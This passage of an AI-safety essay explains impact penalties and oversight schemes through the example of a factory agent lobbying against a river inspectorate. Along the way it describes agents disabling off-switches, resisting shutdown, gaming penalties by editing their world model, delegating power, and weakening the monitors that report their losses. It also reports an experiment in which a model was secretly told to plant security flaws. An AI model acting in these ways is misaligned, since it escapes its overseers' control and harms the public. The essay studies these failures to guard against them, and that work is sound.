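Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe an agent whose quickest route across a room goes through a vase. If speed is all that counts, the agent will break the vase. The designer could add a rule about vases, but would then have to think of everything else the agent might damage. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a general penalty instead:

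score = r − β × d(s, s′)

A state is a full description of the situation, including where the agent is standing and whether the vase is intact. In the formula, r is the reward for the task, s is the state after the agent's action, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β is the weight on the penalty. The weight allows for damage that the task requires. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh that penalty, but the reward for saving two seconds should not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

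To calculate d, they first define how easily the agent can get from one state to another. Let N be the number of steps from state x to state y by the quickest route, and let γ be a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant states count for less. Then

Reach(x, y) = γ^N

(When outcomes are uncertain, this is an expected value.) It equals 1 if the agent is already in y, and 0 if the agent can never get there. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all n possible states y:

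d(s, s′) = (1/n) × Σ max(Reach(s′, y) − Reach(s, y), 0)

The "max" means that a state adds nothing to the penalty if it has become easier to reach. Averaging over all states makes the penalty grow with the damage. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

Suppose a world has only two states, with the waste-water rule either in force or repealed, and γ is 0.9. The agent lobbies successfully for repeal, and would need ten steps to get the rule back. The reachability of the state with the rule in force falls from 1 to 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The repealed state has become easier to reach, so it adds nothing to d, which is 0.65/2, or about 0.33.

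That penalty depends on how fast the agent itself could restore the rule. A skilled lobbyist that could do it in two steps would get a penalty of only about 0.1. If γ is 1, delay doesn't matter, and the penalty is zero as long as the agent could eventually restore the rule. Legislatures can nearly always re-enact a law they have repealed, so with that setting almost no lobbying would count as a side effect.

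### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by goals instead of states. The designer chooses several auxiliary goals, which the agent isn't pursuing but which serve to test how much an action changes what it could achieve. The penalty for an action is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current state, a is the action under consideration, ∅ is doing nothing, and the sum runs over the auxiliary goals i. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal. The vertical bars mean that a gain counts as much as a loss of the same size.

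The units of the auxiliary goals are arbitrary, so Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total that the agent could achieve after doing nothing:

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

If R(s, a) is the reward for the agent's real task and λ is the weight on the penalty, the agent's reward for each action becomes

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Q measures only what the agent itself could achieve. A broken vase counts because the agent can no longer do anything that needs an intact vase, whether or not the vase's owner is upset.

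The measure counts gains as well as losses because an agent can keep or extend its abilities by resisting correction. A designer might still be glad if the agent became more capable in other ways. But an agent that is switched off can achieve nothing, so disabling the off-switch raises what it could achieve on almost every goal, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalize that. Nor would it penalize the factory's agent for lobbying to keep running if a regulator were about to shut it down.

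### The factory's decision

Suppose that lobbying to weaken the river inspectorate costs the factory 1 and saves it 10 in fines, so the agent gains 9 compared with doing nothing. Its designer has chosen three auxiliary goals, with these invented values:

| Auxiliary goal | Attainable after doing nothing | Attainable after lobbying | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the inspectorate to stop illegal dumping upstream | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
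| Keeping the river clean enough for trout | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Delivering orders on time | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The normalised penalty is 0.9/2.0 = 0.45, so lobbying scores

9 − λ × 0.45

and doing nothing scores 0. The weight therefore has to exceed 20 to stop the lobbying. At a weight of 10 the agent still comes out 4.5 ahead, and at 30 it would lose 4.5.

The threshold of 20 depends on the units of reward. If the designer divided all rewards by 9, the agent would gain 1 by lobbying and the threshold would be about 2.2. The threshold also rises with the fines that lobbying avoids. If lobbying saved 100 in fines instead of 10, the penalty would still be 0.45, but the weight would have to exceed 220. A larger fine helps satisfy the deterrence condition, but it also makes it harder for an impact measure to stop lobbying.

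Gains can add to the penalty. If a weaker inspectorate also let the factory deliver faster, raising the third value from 0.6 to 0.9, the normalised penalty would rise from 0.45 to 0.6, and a weight above 15 would be enough. A version that counted only losses would leave the penalty at 0.45.

If the designer had instead chosen sorting parts by colour, keeping the warehouse at 18 degrees, and delivering orders on time, lobbying would change none of these. The penalty would then be zero, and lobbying would score 9 whatever the weight λ.

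### Why a changed institution counts

Markets don't price a rule change because nobody sells the rule, and a court penalises lobbying only if it breaks the law and somebody brings a case. An impact measure calculates its penalty by comparing two situations, so no one has to own the inspectorate, prove an injury or catch the agent. It counts a weakened inspectorate in the same way as physical damage, such as a broken vase.

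But the effect on the inspectorate counts only if the agent's model of the world includes the inspectorate and some auxiliary goal depends on it. Turner and colleagues found that randomly generated goals worked well in tiny simulated worlds, and in one of them five such goals were enough. Each random goal assigned a value to every possible state of that world, so almost any change was likely to affect some of them. A real agent's model leaves most things out. If it represents fines only as a cost per tonne of waste, and lobbying as a way to reduce that cost, then it represents the inspectorate only through that cost. Lower fines might affect random goals defined over that model, but the loss of people who test the river would not.

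The agent may even benefit from a bad model. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that an agent judges its impact by its own model, so it could reduce the penalty by changing the model without changing its conduct.

### Effects that take years

A legislature may vote on a rule long after the agent first lobbies against it. The basic formula handles such delays badly, as Turner and colleagues show with an off-switch. Suppose someone will shut the agent down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. With γ at 0.996, the agent could achieve 250 on that goal by disabling the switch now, or 249 by waiting a step first. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore only 1, even though the agent would achieve almost nothing on that goal if it never disabled the switch.

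If the agent sends a misleading study to a legislator today, it could still retract it tomorrow. The formula compares the best the agent could do from tomorrow onwards if it sends the study with the best it could do if it doesn't, so sending it may seem to change very little.

A remedy is to imagine that the agent takes the action and then does nothing more, and to compare the results with doing nothing from the start. The planning agents in *Conservative Agency* looked nine steps ahead in this way. If each step were a month and the vote came after eighteen months, they would still miss it. Krakovna and colleagues include every future step, with less weight on later ones. If Vₖ is the attainable value k steps ahead, they use

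(1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

Suppose lobbying lowers the first auxiliary value by 0.6 from month 18 onwards. This formula gives a change of 0.6 × γ^18, which is 0.50 if γ is 0.99 but only 0.09 if γ is 0.9. A measure with γ close enough to 1 can therefore register a slow change in the law, provided the agent can predict the vote.

Assuming that the agent does nothing after the action being scored creates a different error. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021), a review of the field, gives the example of an agent that can decide to jump but can't plan its landing. Similarly, if an agent asked a court for a one-week delay and intended to withdraw the request, the request would be scored as if it were never withdrawn. The review suggests using the agent's actual plan instead. That seems better for lobbying too, since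 most campaigns have many steps that only make sense together.

### When other people are lobbying too

The baseline matters more when others are also trying to change the rule. One possible baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so the agent took it off the belt. An agent with this baseline would have a similar reason to oppose any new law, including one that residents had won without the agent's involvement.

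Another option is to compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. That removes the agent's reason to interfere with the residents, but it can lead the agent to undo its own work. In another simulation, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, then put the vase back so that it would break, as it would have without the agent. Similarly, if a residents' group used an agent to save the inspectorate from closure, the agent could collect its reward after the vote and then start campaigning to close the inspectorate.

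Turner and colleagues introduced a third baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the inspectorate has been saved, it is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by destroying it. But Lindner and colleagues note that it is sometimes useful for an agent to undo the effects of its actions. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it before the wind knocks something over, and an agent that wins a temporary waiver during a flood should ask the regulator to end it afterwards. This baseline removes the reason to do either.

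Doing nothing isn't always harmless either. If the factory's tanks would overflow into the river unless the agent opened a valve, deliberately dumping the same water would incur little or no penalty. In a lawsuit, doing nothing can mean missing a deadline and losing by default, so an ordinary defence could count as a major intervention.

The third baseline can also favour whoever attacks an institution first. Suppose the factory's campaign will succeed unless a fishery's agent defends the inspectorate, and both agents have the same auxiliary goals. If the fishery's agent does nothing, its attainable values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, which total 1.1. A successful defence restores them to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. The total change is again 0.9, but the normalised penalty is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, because the baseline is now lower. If the defence is worth 9 to the fishery, a penalty weight above 11 stops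 it. A weight of 15 would therefore stop the fishery's agent but let the factory's agent go ahead.

Part of that imbalance comes from the choice of scale. Turner and colleagues also let the designer divide by the penalty for some mild action, and if both agents used the same divisor, they would face equal penalties. Counting only losses would remove the fishery's penalty, but then the measure would no longer discourage an agent from resisting shutdown.

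### Harm that leaves the agent's options intact

Suppose the agent lobbies to abolish residents' right to sue over polluted wells. The agent isn't a resident, so it could never have used that right. If its own options stay the same, the penalty is zero, however many people the change hurts. Auxiliary goals such as "keep the wells clean" might add a penalty for some of the harm, but only to the extent that the agent could have kept the wells clean.

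Naiff and Goel call such measures indexical because they depend on what one agent can do. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed an alternative that compares billions of facts about the world with what they would have been without the agent. These facts include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. A designer could add the number of river inspections or the share of pollution claims that residents win.

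An impact measure based on facts about the world would register the loss of the right to sue, but someone has to choose the facts and decide how much each one matters. Naiff and Goel describe an agent that slightly disturbs the Earth's motion and predicts that this will alter the planets' orbits in a billion years. A measure based on the mass moved would count that as a larger impact than killing everyone on Earth.

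Indexical measures also have trouble with delegation, because an agent can gain power without increasing its own abilities by creating another agent or persuading a person to act for it. A factory's agent could, for example, set up an industry association that lobbies independently, and the association's influence wouldn't count as a gain for the agent. If the association then weakened the inspectorate, the agent would still lose some options, and a measure with a long enough time horizon would count that loss. But a powerful enough agent might find other ways to achieve the same auxiliary goals, and then the measure would show no loss.

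### Good reforms and ordinary work

An impact measure doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones unless its designer builds in that distinction. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose agent is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The agent may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. If it discovered a free way to capture carbon dioxide, the measure would discourage that too.

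Suppose the factory's agent notices that the inspectors' test misses a common poison. Reporting this would raise the first auxiliary value from 0.8 to 0.95, giving a normalised penalty of 0.075. At a weight of 21, just enough to stop the harmful lobbying, the report would lower the agent's score by about 1.6. If the company gained only 1 in goodwill from the report, the agent would stay silent. Telling its operator instead might not reduce the penalty, because the agent would also have to count what the operator was likely to do with the information.

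To choose goals that reflect which changes are good, a designer would have to write down what people value, and the difficulty of doing that is one reason to use an impact measure. The designer would also have to decide which reforms are desirable, which is what legislatures argue about.

A high weight can also stop ordinary work. Suppose that closing the factory for a day of maintenance gains 2 and has a normalised penalty of 0.2, because the agent can do little while the machines are off. Any weight above 10 prevents the maintenance, but only a weight above 20 prevents the lobbying, so no single weight can stop the lobbying and still allow the maintenance.

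Designers often start with a very high weight on the impact penalty and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be narrow, so a single adjustment can turn an agent that does nothing into one that does harm. Highly sensitive environments make this worse, because an agent that predicts well will foresee large consequences from almost everything it does. Politics is plausibly such an environment, since one email can delay a meeting and the delay can change a vote.

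### Why an operator would install it

Turner and colleagues interpret the weight as roughly how strongly the designer suspects that the stated reward is wrong. That makes sense if the designer wants a clean factory and forgot to tell the agent not to pollute the river, but less sense if an operator wants lower fines and is happy to get them by lobbying, because the agent then hasn't misunderstood what the operator wants.

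In the example, such an operator loses 9 every time the measure works. The operator could remove the measure, or only lower its weight from 21 to 19, which an outsider would find hard to notice. A law could require a minimum weight, but some agency would have to check the weight, the auxiliary goals and the model. The factory would then have a reason to weaken that agency as well.

An impact measure is more promising where the operator doesn't want the lobbying. A company might be horrified to learn that its purchasing agent had started a campaign against a regulator, and the measure could stop the agent even if the company hadn't foreseen that campaign.

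### What researchers have tested

The early tests used grid worlds, small simulations in which an agent moves from square to square. Turner and colleagues used five, four of them from other researchers' earlier work. The agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, save a vase and then put it back in danger, or block a pallet on its way to someone. An agent using their full method avoided the undesirable behaviour in all five. An agent using the original form of relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests, though Turner and colleagues expected it to pass with a better baseline and a penalty on gains.

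The exact version of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a grid world. In 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation in larger simulations based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. These environments were harder but contained no organisations or laws.

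Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the method to language-model agents. Several weaker AI systems, called overseers, score each action the agent might take and a cautious baseline action. If qᵢ(s, a) is overseer i's score for action a, and a₀ is the baseline action, the penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

This replaces what the agent could achieve with what the overseers think of the action, so an overseer could in principle object to harm that leaves the agent's own options intact. The weight also adjusts itself. After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the weight by

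new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

where α is the rate of bad outcomes that the designer will accept and η controls the size of the adjustment. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss will not exceed α if the baseline action is always safe and every other action has a penalty above zero. The weight that stops an action is its gain divided by its penalty, as in the lobbying example, so overseers who see no difference between lobbying and doing nothing can't stop it.

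Researchers tested this on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions to each, and half the time the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, oversaw the agent. Each copy saw the proposed code and only a few files from the project.

| Method | Flawed solutions chosen | Problems solved |
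|---|---|---|
| Always the most thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Calibrated method, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always the least thorough solution | 0% | 12.0% |

The method met its target, but the agent lost most of its extra ability to solve problems. The loss was smaller in a text adventure with moral choices, where a 10% target reduced avoidable ethical violations from 21.5% to 10.9% and lowered the agent's reward only from 54 to 49.

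An agent held to a target for its average loss could still lobby some of the time. If the gain of 9 is scaled to 0.9 and the overseers' penalty is also 0.9, a weight of 1 stops the lobbying. With η at 0.3, α at 0.05 and a starting weight of 0, the agent could complete four campaigns before the weight passed 1. After ten decisions without a loss, the weight would drop below 1 again and the agent could run a fifth. A bad outcome in one decision out of twenty may be acceptable for minor mistakes, but a factory may need to defeat its regulator only once. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

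The system also has to learn about its losses. If it relied on the river inspectorate to report pollution, a successful campaign against the inspectorate would make the losses seem to disappear. The weight would then fall after every decision, and the agent would become less cautious because it had done the damage.

None of these experiments included a court or regulator that could penalise the agent and that the agent could weaken. The off-switch comes closest, since it constrains the agent and the agent can disable it. Researchers could test this more directly by adding an impact measure to the market experiment proposed earlier, in which firms could pay to weaken enforcement. They could run it once with auxiliary goals that depend on enforcement and once with goals that don't.

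### Designing agents to follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars, proposes that AI agents in high-stakes roles should refuse to break important laws even when their operators want them to. The article contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their operators loyally and break the law whenever it is advantageous. A henchman might bribe or intimidate legislators and judges.

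As with Kolt's legal alignment, such an agent would presumably still be free to lobby, which the article doesn't discuss in detail. If it got the waste-water rule repealed, it would then be free to dump the water. O'Keefe and his co-authors do recognise the general problem, since they expect law-following agents to have strong incentives to find and exploit gaps in the law before legislators can close them.

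| Action | Law-following agent | Agent with an impact measure that covers the inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Bribing an inspector | Refuses | Penalty if enforcement changes |
| Lobbying to weaken the inspectorate | May do it | Penalty |
| Lobbying to strengthen the inspectorate | May do it | Penalty |
| Cheating a supplier out of $50 | Refuses | Little or no penalty |

The law could therefore rule out dishonest methods while the impact measure discourages large changes made by honest ones. The law also leaves people's own lobbying alone, and it doesn't require a designer to guess which institutions matter. But designers would still have to decide which laws the agent must follow. An agent that obeyed only the core of the criminal law might ignore a rule requiring lobbyists to disclose who pays them.

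When a statute is unclear, a law-following agent also has to decide what the law is, and it could do this by predicting how a court would rule. O'Keefe and his co-authors say the prediction must ignore the agent's ability to bribe the judge, hide evidence or persuade the president to pardon it. Otherwise an agent with enough influence could treat nearly anything as legal. This restriction limits how the agent interprets existing law, but it doesn't stop it from asking a legislature to change the law.

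Operators have little more reason to accept a built-in duty to obey the law than to accept an impact measure. The article says any such duty hinders the operator's goals, so it suggests requiring some agents, especially those used in government, to pass a test before anyone can use them. Whoever runs the test would become another target for pressure.

Law-following agents could also give companies much more reason to influence courts, if one judge's interpretation changed the behaviour of every such agent. The article suggests assigning these disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country, which would make it harder to know whom to pressure. This would not protect the legislature, though, and repealing a single statute could release every law-following agent from it at once.
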